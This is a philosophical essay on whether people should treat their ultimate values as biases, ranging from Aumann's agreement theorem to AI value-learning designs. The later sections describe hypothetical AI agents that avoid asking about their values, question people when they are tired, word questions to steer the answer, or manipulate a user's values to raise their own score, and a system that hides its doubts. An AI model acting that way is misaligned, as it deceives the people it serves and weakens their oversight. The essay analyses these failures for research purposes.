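Suppose that Ben also starts to doubt his equal weighting, and that he and Ana are willing to learn from each other. People who advise treating ultimate values as biases hope that this would bring their views closer together. Whether this would happen depends largely on whether there is a correct weight.

### Aumann's theorem

The best-known result about rational agreement concerns beliefs. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people can't knowingly hold different opinions about the same claim. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004) illustrates this with John and Mary, who both glimpse a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes that John is honest and would draw the same conclusions as her from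 the same information, she can infer from his opinion that he noticed something she didn't. She has no reason to prefer her own glimpse just because it was hers. If they keep exchanging opinions, they should end up with the same one, even if they never describe their evidence.

The theorem has three conditions:

- John and Mary have a common prior, so they would have the same degrees of belief if they had the same information.
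- They change their beliefs by the standard rules of probability.
- Their opinions are common knowledge, which means that each knows both opinions, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The proof is short. Let E be the claim that the car is a Ford, and let M be the set of all the situations that are compatible with their common knowledge. John has different evidence in different parts of M, but his probability for E is the same number, a, in all of them. Averaging over the parts, weighted by how likely each one is, gives:

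p(E | M) = Σ p(part | M) × a = a.

The same reasoning gives p(E | M) = b for Mary, whose probability is b. Since p is their common prior, both equations give the value of the same quantity, so a = b.

Cowen and Hanson report that much weaker conditions are enough for agreement. If John and Mary have common knowledge only that his estimate of the car's age is at least as high as hers, the two estimates must be equal. If they are nearly certain of each other's opinions and honesty, their own opinions must be close. They can have many biases, provided each can recognise and correct for them, as a chief executive corrects for unreliable reports from subordinates. Agreement is much harder to guarantee without a common prior, and Hanson proposed his pre-rationality condition partly to defend that assumption.

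The proof doesn't apply to utility functions, because it relies on John's and Mary's opinions both coming from the same function p, applied to different evidence. Ana and Ben may share p, but they have different utility functions. Given the same information, they agree about who would benefit from each choice, but Ana still scores the options 30 and 20 while Ben scores them 10 and 20. If Ana learns Ben's weight, she learns something about Ben but nothing new about the 30 people.

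Cowen and Hanson think the theorem can cover morality when people believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. "The correct weight is above 2" would then be a claim like "the car is a Ford". But the correct weight, like the hundredth digit of pi, is presumably the same in every possible situation, so Ben couldn't have learned it from a glimpse that Ana missed. If Ana and Ben disagree about it, the difference has to come from how they think. Cowen and Hanson note that people's beliefs depend partly on their style of analysis, their assumptions and what they have been thinking about recently. They advise someone who wants the truth, and doesn't know which of these mental contexts is most reliable, to average the estimates from many of them.

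### A model in which the advice works

Let μ be the correct weight for a benefit to a compatriot. Suppose that person i's own weight is

w_i = μ + e_i,

where e_i is a personal error. The errors are zero on average, and each has variance σ², which is the average of its square. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of n errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The average of the n weights therefore has variance σ²/n around the correct weight.

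Suppose that Ana, Ben and three other donors have weights of 3, 1, 1, 1.5 and 1. The average is 7.5/5 = 1.5. At that weight, 10 compatriots count as much as 15 foreigners, so the donors should help the 20 foreigners. The spread of the five weights gives an estimate of about 0.75 for σ², so the average has a variance of about 0.15 and a typical error of about 0.4. The correct weight could still be above 2, which would favour the compatriots, but this is fairly unlikely.

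If all five donors accept this model, think they are equally reliable and have no other information about μ, each should adopt 1.5 as a best estimate. Ana has to move furthest because she started furthest from the others. The donors end up agreeing, and their shared estimate is on average closer to the truth than any one donor's original estimate, as supporters of the advice hope.

People who grow up in the same country probably don't make independent errors, however. Split each error into a part that everyone shares, with variance ρσ², and a part that is the person's own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The correlation between any two people's errors is then ρ. Averaging shrinks only the personal part, so the variance of the average is

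σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.3 and n = 100, the variance is σ²(0.3 + 0.007), or about 0.31σ². If the errors were independent, it would be 0.01σ². Consulting four people with independent errors would be better than consulting these hundred, because the variance would be only 0.25σ².

The donors can't detect the shared part by comparing their weights, because it shifts every weight by the same amount and leaves the differences between the weights unchanged. Suppose the correct weight is 2.5, but a fashion for cosmopolitan ideas has lowered everybody's weight by 1. The average is still 1.5, and the donors help the foreigners when they should have helped the compatriots (25 against 20). Adding more donors influenced by the same fashion wouldn't correct this. If there is a moral truth and evolution has led people away from it, some errors may be common to the whole species, and averaging over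 human beings wouldn't remove them.

### The same average without a true value

If there is no correct weight, the donors can still calculate an average of 1.5, but it doesn't estimate anything. Suppose five more donors join, each with a weight of 3. The average rises to 2.25, and the group now favours the compatriots by 22.5 to 20. The newcomers' weights are evidence only if there is a correct weight. Otherwise they only count as votes, and Ben may have good reasons to accept the group's decision but no reason to care more about compatriots than he did before.

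The donors would also have to negotiate over what to average. They could instead average how much a foreigner counts relative to a compatriot, which gives weights of 1/3, 1, 1, 2/3 and 1, and an average of 0.8. In a choice between 10 compatriots and 14 foreigners, the original average favours the compatriots by 15 to 14, while the new one favours the foreigners by 11.2 to 10. Someone who believes in a correct weight can at least ask on which scale people's errors tend to cancel. If there is no correct weight, there are no errors to cancel, so Ana will want the original average and Ben the new one.

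### Three hypotheses about reflection

Anti-realists can still hope for convergence, in which agents come to hold the same ultimate values after reflection. This is a prediction about what reflection does to minds, and it could come true even if there are no moral facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in a series on how to make the long-term future go better, distinguishes three possibilities:

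- **Divergence:** even in good conditions, beings with different preferences hardly converge at all.
- **Human convergence:** human beings generally converge with one another, but aliens and AI systems generally don't converge with them.
- **Broad convergence:** a fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AI systems would all converge.

Carlsmith makes a case for divergence in one of his essays on "otherness and control". He starts from Yudkowsky's worry that a very powerful AI system with slightly wrong values would produce a future worth almost nothing. Part of Yudkowsky's reasoning is that failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs but not its utility function, so an AI system that reflected on its values could make them coherent in many different ways. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't apply to people. Their values aren't fully coherent either, and how they make them coherent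 may depend on accidents. For example, Yudkowsky thinks that value would be lost if people gave up boredom and repeated a single perfect experience for ever, but some of Carlsmith's friends hold values that would allow this.

People's everyday choices may hide how much their values differ. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track before they separate. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. But if they had the power to rearrange the universe, the utilitarians might fill it with pleasure and the believers with hymns.

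Forethought similarly suggests that people's values may be close now because people have reflected so little. Two people who set off from the same spot are bound to be near each other after 10 metres, but they may not be after 100 miles. Ana and Ben have only one number to settle, but even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. In its essay, Forethought calls open choices like these "free parameters" and sees no reason why anti-realists should all settle them in the same way.

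The case for human convergence starts from what people have in common, including their bodies, their genes and the way their minds work. They already widely agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. According to the World Values Survey, societies also tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more as they grow richer. Forethought doubts that this evidence supports much convergence. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on its value while disagreeing about what they want for its own sake. Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And modern people are bound to approve of a trend towards modern values, because that trend produced their own values.

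Carlsmith likewise describes convergence among humans as a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Present agreement seems to be weak evidence for it. But how much convergence people need depends on what they have to decide. If everybody's weight settled somewhere between 1 and 1.9, Ana and Ben might still have different ultimate values, but they would no longer disagree about 10 compatriots and 20 foreigners. Carlsmith and Forethought are mainly thinking about a future in which somebody optimises whole galaxies, where a small difference in values could matter enormously. People whose values differ too much for that future might still agree about most of the choices they face now.

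Broad convergence would need something that leads very different minds to the same values. Forethought suggests that the arguments for the correct moral view might be much stronger than those for any other, or that good experiences might incline whoever has them to believe that they are good. Smith's claim that ideal agents would all want to help one another would, if true, also support broad convergence. The writer C. S. Lewis, whom Carlsmith discusses, believed that cultures everywhere had recognised a single moral law, and collected quotations to illustrate this. *Science-informed normativity*, a LessWrong post, suggests that when people revise the concepts in which they express their values, values that once looked very different may turn out to concern the same thing. It adds that similar values may instead end up far apart, because small details of the revision matter so much.

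A moral truth might not bring people's values together even if everyone could discover it. Forethought expects that such a truth would strike most people as very weird. Some will prefer not to find out if believing it would change what they want, and if it wouldn't, they could all believe it and carry on as before. Ana could sincerely accept 1.5 as the best estimate of the correct weight and still care three times as much about compatriots. Her values would follow her estimate only if she wanted to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought suspects that few people are like this, and that most just want more of the things they like.

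Of the three hypotheses, Forethought finds human convergence the least plausible. Shared human preferences seem too imprecise to settle all the free parameters, and anything in the world that could settle them should settle them for other minds too. This is a good argument if convergence has to be very precise, but ordinary human similarities might be enough for the rougher agreement that Ana and Ben need.

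The essay still recommends acting mostly as if broad convergence were true, because an individual can do more good if it is. Suppose people diverge, and someone with a billionth of all power increases it a hundredfold. By her own standards, the future is still worth only about a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. If there is broad convergence, she can do better by helping humanity survive and flourish, since others would then create much of what she values. This gives her a reason to bet on broad convergence, but it doesn't make it more likely.

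### Does reflection narrow disagreement?

Professional philosophers offer a partial test, since many have spent years thinking about moral questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, presented moral scenarios in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. The scenarios concerned the principle of double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck, which is the influence of chance outcomes on how people judge an act. The order affected the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The philosophers seem to have adjusted their principles to fit their judgements, which counts against the hope that people will use their principles to correct unreliable judgements.

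A second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), compared philosophers with other academics. The problems included a trolley case and a version of a well-known puzzle about a disease, in which the same outcomes are described either as lives saved or as deaths. The order of the cases and the wording influenced the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. The researchers also made participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. The delay didn't reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among people who already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on the issues in question.

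In these experiments, expertise and a pause for thought didn't remove order effects, which are a fairly simple source of error. The results leave open where philosophers would end up after far more reflection than anyone has time for. Order effects are also among the easier errors to average out, because a researcher can present the cases to different people in different orders. Errors that come from lasting traits may be harder to remove. The philosopher Kevin Tobia and his colleagues cite evidence that extraversion can predict some of philosophers' intuitions, and long reflection presumably wouldn't change how extraverted someone is.

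Surveys give some idea of how much philosophers still disagree after their training. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers put 30 questions to 931 philosophers from 99 departments in the first PhilPapers Survey (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Among a wider group of 3,226 respondents, 52.5% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 30.9% anti-realism (Econlib, 2009). The split was almost the same on whether the mind is physical, with 54.0% on one side and 29.2% on the other. Few people would conclude from this that there is no fact about whether the mind is physical, so the split over realism is weak evidence that there are no moral facts. It is better evidence that people can still disagree widely after years of reflection.

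A survey taken at one time can't show whether the philosophers disagreed even more before they started reflecting. Bourget and Chalmers partly addressed this in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which tracked how views had changed since 2009 and expanded the survey to 1,785 philosophers and 100 questions. But even a clear trend towards agreement would be hard to interpret. Philosophers teach, hire and review one another, so views might spread through pressure to conform, as disapproval of polygamy did among Mormons.

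Discussion doesn't reliably bring people closer to agreement either. Cowen and Hanson observe that people who disagree about politics, morality or religion often move further apart after talking at length. If Mary were updating as Aumann's theorem requires, she couldn't predict whether John's next estimate would be higher or lower than the one she had just given, but in laboratory experiments people can make such predictions. Cowen and Hanson suspect that people start by assuming they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. If each of the five donors made the same assumption and trusted their own weight more than the others', they would go on disagreeing even if there were a correct weight.

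### What compromise secures

Agents whose ultimate values never converge can still compromise by acting on a joint policy. Forethought considers this a more realistic route to a very good future than widespread convergence. In one of its examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. He agrees to recycle if she stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

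Ana and Ben could run a joint fund by making the kind of trade the delegates made in Ana's imaginary parliament, even if neither of them doubted their own values. Each would give way on decisions where they have little at stake, in return for getting their way where they have a lot.

Such trades depend on people caring about different things. Forethought points out that two people who both care most about worship, but disagree about which god to worship, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Partial convergence could therefore make compromise harder. In other cases, the same resources can almost fully satisfy both sides. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society whose members are blissful and wise.

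People can also compromise by leaving each other alone. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but under liberal norms they shouldn't interfere as long as nobody gets hurt. By the same norms, Ana and Ben can each give away their own money as they like. Carlsmith also thinks that being nice involves caring to some extent about other people's preferences for their own sake, which is different from adopting them. If Ana is nice in this sense, she has a reason to respect Ben's wishes even if she doesn't think his weight is any more likely to be correct.

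These norms can give Ana and Ben peace, secure property and the chance to trade, but don't guarantee either a good outcome by their own standards. The norms also depend partly on power. Carlsmith argues that people with different values have managed to live together partly because nobody could impose their values on everyone else. The 10 compatriots and 20 foreigners take no part in the bargaining, so their share depends on how much Ana and Ben care about them. Similarly, Forethought points out that chickens can't organise or go on strike for better treatment.

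Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

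### When only some agents discount their values

People who treat their own values as biases can lose out in a similar way, without anyone threatening them. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to run their fund on the average of their weights, which is 2. Ana then thinks about the accidents of her upbringing and moves halfway towards Ben, from 3 to 2, while Ben stays at 1. The fund's weight falls to 1.5. In a choice between 10 compatriots and 16 foreigners, the fund would have favoured the compatriots by 20 to 16, but now it favours the foreigners by 16 to 15. By Ana's original weight of 3, this loses 14 (30 less 16). If she keeps moving halfway towards Ben each time she notices they disagree, her weight will fall to 1.5, then 1.25, and eventually almost to 1.

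Ana and Ben will then have converged on 1, but only because Ben refused to move. If he had been the one with doubts, they would have converged on 3, so their agreement is no evidence that 1 is the correct weight. If there is a correct weight and they are equally reliable, Ana should move to 2 and stop there, because Ben's opinion is only one piece of evidence however often he repeats it. She should also ask the fund to average the weights they held before their discussion. Otherwise it will count Ben's opinion twice, once in his weight and again in hers.

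If there is no correct weight, Ana learns nothing about what matters by conceding and only gives Ben more control over the fund. Ben could gain still more control by exaggerating. Claiming a weight of 0 would lower the average of his weight and Ana's original 3 from 2 to 1.5. Eric, who pretends to have doubts so that others will listen to him, would do well among people who sincerely doubt their own values.

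Ana could protect herself by moving only as far as Ben does, in keeping with Lenman's demand for reciprocity. This is a sensible way to compromise but a poor way to look for a correct weight, because Ben's stubbornness doesn't make Ana's original weight any more likely to be right.

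## Does value learning for AI assume that ultimate values are biases?

Suppose Ana and Ben hand their joint fund over to an AI system. The system needs to know how much weight to give compatriots, but its designers may not know the right weight. They could have the system learn it. The system would then treat its present values as provisional, which looks a lot like treating them as biases. But designers can build it to do this without treating Ana's and Ben's values as provisional.

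### Dewey's learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one. *Value Learning*, a LessWrong page, quotes his name for the idea, "uncertainty over utility functions". The agent gives each function U a probability that depends on everything it has done and observed, its history h. In simplified notation, the value of an action A is

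V(A) = Σ P(h|A) × [Σ P(U|h) × U(h)].

The outer sum runs over the histories that might follow from A, and the inner sum over the functions in the pool. The agent picks the action with the highest value.

Suppose Ana's assistant works this way and has two functions in its pool. One gives compatriots a weight of 3, the other a weight of 1, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. The assistant then sees Ana help 10 compatriots instead of 20 foreigners. If its designers assume that people with a weight of 3 make this choice 90% of the time and people with a weight of 1 make it 10% of the time, the probability of the weight of 3 rises to 0.9 (0.45 / 0.5). It would also rise to 0.9 if Clara made the same choice, although she values everyone equally and only has a pull towards what is near. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the assistant cannot tell the two women apart unless its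 designers assume something about how people err.

The assistant treats its own starting guess as correctable. It doesn't treat Ana's weight as a bias, because her weight is what it is trying to learn. Dewey's formula also allows the designers to write P(U|h) so that moral arguments count as evidence and Ana's choices don't. The assistant might then conclude that her weight is wrong.

The formula also shows what the assistant can't question. Let U\*(h) stand for the whole inner sum. U\* gives each history one number, and that number never changes, so the formula becomes

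V(A) = Σ P(h|A) × U\*(h).

This is the ordinary expected utility of an agent with a single utility function. So an assistant that seems to revise its ultimate values can equally well be described as keeping one ultimate value, U\*, and learning facts that bear on it. *Value learners & wireheading*, another LessWrong page, makes the related point that the agent's probability distribution defines which actions and observations may change its utility function. If nothing in the pool gives weight to animals, no evidence will lead the assistant to care about them.

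### When a learner would rather not ask

An agent that is still learning values already has some, and they can distort what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that can either bake one cake or kill three people. It has a credence of 0.5 that only cakes have value and 0.5 that only deaths do, with each cake or death worth 1. Before acting, it can ask about its values, and it will believe the answer.

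Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking a cake, which is worth 0.5 to it now, and an even chance of killing three people, which is worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The formula above avoids this mistake because it evaluates each history with the probabilities the agent would have by the end of that history. A cake would then be worth 1 if the answer was "cake", and three deaths would be worth 3 if the answer was "death", so asking would be worth 2.

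But the formula doesn't prevent a subtler mistake. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly split between cake and death and kill three people, for an expected utility of 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If its options were instead to bake three cakes or kill one person, it would give up some utility to hear the answer.

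Ana's assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it has a credence of 0.5 in each weighting and can help either 10 compatriots or 12 foreigners. Helping the compatriots scores 20 (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10) and helping the foreigners scores 12. If it predicts that Ana would tell it today to count everyone equally, asking her would lead it to help the foreigners, so it does better by its own scoring if it doesn't ask. It would do better still to wait until a flood has hit her home town and ask her then, when she would probably give compatriots a weight of 3 and helping them would score 30.

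Armstrong lists other ways an agent could steer its own education. It could question people when they are tired, or word the questions to suggest an answer. Since people react differently to the two trolley cases, it could also ask only about the one that would give it the rule it wants. An assistant that did this would be biased in the full critical sense, since it would systematically depart from the standard of finding out what Ana values.

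Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For each utility function, the agent's present credence that the function is correct must equal the credence it expects, on average, to have after any action it might take. If the agent knows that the answer will be "cake", it must already believe that "cake" is correct, so it gains nothing by not asking.

The condition on averages isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects to score 1.5, since it will make three of something it half values. Now a reliable source offers to tell it that whichever thing is harder to make is the valuable one. The agent would then make only one, for a score of 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet its average credence in cake is 0.5 whether it listens or not. Armstrong therefore requires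 the condition to hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(U)|h, A)] = P(C(U)|h), for every function U and action A,

where C(U) is the claim that U is correct. He isn't sure how to build an agent that satisfies this, or whether the condition is too strong to be useful.

He also describes an agent that never doubts its values but lets people replace them. It pursues one utility function, u, until it receives an approved signal, and then pursues another, v. The designers adjust its score so that it has no reason to block or seek the signal. If it expects 20 from continuing with u and 50 from v, its score after the change is v − 50 + 20, so it expects 20 either way. The people in charge can treat this agent's values as mistakes, although the agent never does. One drawback is that it would sacrifice anything it might value later to gain even slightly by its present values.

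### When there is nothing left to learn

In Armstrong's framework, an agent may remain uncertain which utility function is correct even when it has all the morally relevant information. Suppose Ana's assistant ends with a probability of 0.6 for the weight of 3 and 0.4 for the weight of 1, and that a benefit to a foreigner counts as 1 in either case. Its average weight is 2.2 (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1). From then on, it will make the same choices between compatriots and foreigners as an assistant that is certain the weight is 2.2. It has no reason to consult Ana, because nothing she says will change its probabilities.

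This is a problem for anyone who hopes that uncertainty will keep an AI system open to correction. Armstrong's learner seeks information about values only to make better decisions, so its uncertainty gives it a reason to listen only while it might learn something. Any uncertainty that remains after that is much like the partial commitment of the idealised Ana, who had also finished inquiring.

It is also unclear what such an agent would still be uncertain about. Armstrong does not take a realist stance, and defines a moral fact as a fact that the agent's programming makes relevant to its morality. He notes that an agent could ignore the true morality even if there were one. "Correct" therefore means correct by the standard the designers chose, which may be a bad one.

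### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a target that does allow people's present values to be mistaken. An AI system would work out what people would want if they were better informed, thought more quickly, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version for a very advanced system, whose builders would have to be extremely confident they could align it with a complicated target. The system would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people, after extrapolation, would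 predictably want the same things.

This is close to idealising subjectivism, with a requirement of agreement added. If Ana and Ben keep their weights of 3 and 1 after idealisation, they still agree about helping 50 foreigners over 10 compatriots, and the system could act on that. Their wishes don't converge if there are only 20 foreigners. The system can then decline to act on either wish without treating it as mistaken, so it needn't treat either weight as a bias.

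But doing nothing about a disagreement has consequences too. If 60 people out of 100 would favour the compatriots after extrapolation, someone has to decide whether 60% counts as "most". If the designers require 90%, the system does not intervene, and whoever controls the money now will decide. The designers have also fixed the list of improvements and decided that only existing human beings have a say.

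Growing up further together is the most troublesome improvement on the list. If Ana and Ben had grown up together in Ana's town, they might both have a weight of 3, and if they had grown up in Ben's, they might both have a weight of 1. Their wishes would converge either way, but the extrapolation would have produced the agreement instead of revealing it. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to follow people's wishes about how their wishes should be extrapolated. This gives Ana and Ben some say over which town they grow up in, but they may disagree about that too.

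The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge as one of the proposal's main problems, along with the enormous difficulty of programming it. Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete two days after he published it, according to a note he added to the paper.

### Free agents

Dewey's learner can take its answers from people, and coherent extrapolated volition takes them from idealised people. Campolo (2023), in *Free agents*, wants an AI system to work out for itself what is good. The designer gives it a starting evaluation, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and the system tends to move towards states with higher numbers. It can also take "mental actions" in a private workspace, such as copying in information or comparing two items. By trying these actions out, it learns to combine them into reasoning, which can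 then change the evaluation.

Campolo illustrates this with a robot that has some rules about how to act and others about what to believe. When it sees yellow, it comes to believe yellow is the most important colour, but at first this belief doesn't affect its actions. A monitor checks for conflicts between the robot's actions and its beliefs about value, and rewrites its rules of action to fit the beliefs. Eventually the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones for New Year's Eve. In a free agent, the beliefs about value would come from reasoning the agent had learned. Campolo also imagines asking a language model what training objective would have made it more ethical, training a new model on that objective, and repeating the process.

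Of these designs, the free agent comes closest to treating ultimate values as biases. Its starting evaluation is whatever its designer happened to give it, much as evolution and upbringing gave Ana hers, and Campolo hopes it will outgrow this. He thinks a free agent built 500 years ago would have opposed witch-hunts if it had even a hint of moral understanding. That seems optimistic, since an agent educated on the books of the time might have joined in. Campolo recognises this danger in his example of Alfred, who grew up in a cult that censored everything else and shaped even the way he reasons. Alfred is more biased than most people, though he thinks he is immune to many fallacies.

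The starting evaluation could have a similar influence on a free agent. The agent learns to reason because reasoning helps it reach states it already values, so its first values help shape the reasoning it will later use to judge them. A commenter on the post considered the starting evaluation extremely central and thought Campolo was neglecting it, presumably because he expected all starting points to lead to the same place. Campolo replied that he expects some convergence but doesn't know how much, and that experiments would have to show how much the starting point matters.

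Another commenter pointed out that an agent that assigns a single number to each state of the world can't represent doubt. Campolo expects a free agent to learn to reason under uncertainty and then apply this reasoning to its own values. His sketch doesn't explain how, and he acknowledges that it leaves many details open.

### Human values as adaptations

Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, makes a more biological proposal, which starts with a theory of where people's errors come from. It would define human values as the evolved adaptations that people have about outcomes. These adaptations rank some outcomes clearly but leave others open, so they don't amount to a utility function. For example, they rule out killing everyone but don't settle how much individual freedom a society should give up for cohesion. An AI system would count as aligned if its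 utility function fitted the rankings that people broadly share.

Errors arise when people live in conditions different from those in which their values evolved. The evolved taste for sugar and fat, for instance, now gives people diabetes. Dearnaley expects AI systems to consider whether to respect such values, replace them with better-adapted ones, find a compromise, or develop better versions of weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. He admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't answer this. When a value is seriously maladaptive and has no easy fix, he falls back on something like coherent extrapolated volition, with the extra condition that people "were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

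The proposal usefully names its standard, but it is unclear what that standard implies about Ana. Dearnaley thinks that evolved fairness tells people to count every member of their society equally, and that trade has made the whole world one society. On that view, Ana should count the foreigners equally. A commenter objected that "my tribe" is a human value too, and that concern for everyone came late and is unusual. Evolutionary theory doesn't settle how far Ana's society extends, and if it is only her country, the same evolved fairness might support her partiality.

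Dearnaley also allows a value's definition to include a person's upbringing. If people who grow up in a dangerous time consistently care more about social cohesion, and this tendency is an adaptation, then "care more about cohesion if you grew up in danger" would be a human value. Suppose Ana's weight is 3 because her country was under attack when she was a child. Her weight would then be a proper human value for someone with her childhood, although a safer childhood might have left her with a weight of 1. She could accept this explanation and still wonder whether she should keep that weight, a question Dearnaley deliberately sets aside.

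His standard can also lead to disputed conclusions. He argues that giving moral weight to aligned AI systems is a maladaptive error, whether or not they can suffer, because people built them and didn't evolve alongside them. He offers this as practical advice, not as a moral claim. But his argument gives someone who cares about suffering for its own sake no reason to think this concern is mistaken, only that it may be dangerous for humans.

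### Does something always stay fixed?

The same objection seems to apply to all these designs. A designer can let an AI system question its values, but the system needs some criterion for deciding which ones to change, and it doesn't question that criterion. The designer would then have treated every value as a possible bias except the ultimate one.

The complaint is right about Dewey's learner, since U\* never changes. It also seems right about Armstrong's replaceable agent, which accepts new values only in the way its program prescribes. But as a claim about every possible design, it runs together two different ideas:

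- Whenever an agent revises a value, it relies on some standard that it isn't questioning at the time.
- There is some standard that the agent never questions.

The first seems unavoidable, but the second doesn't follow from it, just as "everyone has a mother" doesn't imply that one woman is everyone's mother. A free agent might give up its partiality today because it conflicts with the agent's concern for fairness, then revise its idea of fairness tomorrow in the light of something else. Coherent extrapolated volition could change in a similar way. LessWrong Wiki reports that Yudkowsky distinguished between the procedure as an "initial dynamic" and as a good place to live. If the procedure is only a starting point, the extrapolated people could ask the system to replace it.

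The starting standard keeps some influence even then, because it helps determine its replacement. If the first procedure consults only humans, they will decide whether the second one should consider animals. The process can still be coherent, because Hanson's reply to Callard, that people can test some beliefs while holding others fixed, applies to AI systems too. But the designers' choice of the first standard is a value judgement, even if the process is called "learning".

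### A system that questions its task

A capable system might also question whether it should serve people's values at all. Nobody has settled whether moral realism is true, so a system that is good at philosophy should presumably be unsure. If realism is true, people may want the wrong things, and the system may be obliged to do something else. If what is valuable for an agent depends on its own idealised values, the system's idealised values may be ones that no human shares. It could therefore never be certain that serving people was right.

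Some AI alignment researchers worry that training a system to be sure of this would damage its reasoning. The system might adopt a strong form of anti-realism because that view gives it the fewest reasons for doubt. It might also be uncertain about everyone's values except its own, or learn to hide its doubts.

One reply is to divide the work, so that one system does philosophy and another carries out instructions. That could help, as long as people can judge the philosophy before they act on it. Another reply is that an agent can accept correction as a policy. Ana can let Ben decide what to do with some of the joint fund without believing that he is right, and an AI system could likewise let Ana overrule it while doubting how much weight she should get.

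A system that was a much better philosopher than Ana might wonder why it should keep to that policy. The best reason seems to be that Ana can't easily distinguish a system that has understood something she has missed from one whose training has gone wrong, since both would tell her that her values were mistaken. If she has to let the first act against her wishes, she has to let the second do so too. A system that understood this could keep its doubts, explain them to her and still wait for her decision. But it has this reason only if it cares about the harm a faulty system in its place would do.

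### Lock-in and drift

If designers fix a system's values too firmly, they may lock in a mistake. If they let the values change too freely, the system may drift away from anything that people endorse. Suppose the correct weight for some value is 1.5 and the system starts with 3. If designers lock in that weight, the error stays at 1.5. Suppose instead that the system revises the weight repeatedly, and each revision removes a fifth of the remaining error but adds a new random error with a variance of 0.04. After many revisions, the variance v of the error settles where v = 0.64v + 0.04. It is then about 0.11, so the typical error is about 0.33, much smaller than the locked-in error of 1.5.

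If the revisions remove none of the old error, each one adds 0.04 to the variance. After 100 revisions they have added 4, and the typical error has grown from 1.5 to 2.5 (the square root of 1.5² + 4). The system would have done better to keep its first weight. So the case for revision depends on something pulling values back towards the truth, not just on admitting that the present values may be wrong.

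If there is no correct weight, people's endorsement might provide the pull. But the system can affect what they endorse, which *Value Learning* lists as a potential challenge. Suppose the assistant scores its actions by whatever Ana values afterwards, counting a benefit to a foreigner as 1. Persuading her to raise her weight for compatriots from 3 to 5 would increase the score for helping 10 of them from 30 to 50, with no extra benefit to anyone. Even without manipulation, her weight could fall to 0 in steps of 0.1, with Ana approving each step by the values she held at the time, though the result might have appalled her at the start.

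The system could ask the original Ana to approve every change, perhaps by consulting a record of her views. But a permanent veto based on people's original values is a form of lock-in. Slaveholders could have used such a veto to keep slavery.

A more promising approach is to fix only what people need in order to notice and undo mistakes. Designers could forbid a system to kill people, remove its overseers or take over their decisions, and could require a record of every change in its values. Within those limits, the system could spread its credence over many moral views and change those credences no more than the evidence requires. Suppose it gives a credence of 1/3 to each of the weights 1, 2 and 3, then accepts evidence that the average should be 1.5. The smallest change that produces this average, as measured by relative entropy, gives the three weights credences of about 0.616, 0.268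 and 0.116. Ana's weight becomes less likely, but later evidence could make it more likely again. Splitting the credence evenly between 1 and 2 would also produce an average of 1.5, but would rule out 3 for no reason. This method doesn't settle what counts as evidence about values, which remains disputed.

These limits express values too, but people with very different aims have reason to accept them. Dearnaley likewise stresses avoiding extinction and other irreversible choices that people might regret. Dale and Saad's advice to err on the side of too little change also makes sense for a powerful system that acts on its values. It is less compelling for a system that only gives advice, which can propose a new value and leave people to decide. An assistant that comes to think the weight should be 1.5 could explain its reasons to Ana and keep using 3 until she agrees. If it is right, each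 decision in the meantime to help 10 compatriots instead of 20 foreigners loses 5 in value (20 less 15). Ana can prevent further losses by changing her mind, but that won't help the foreigners she has already passed over.
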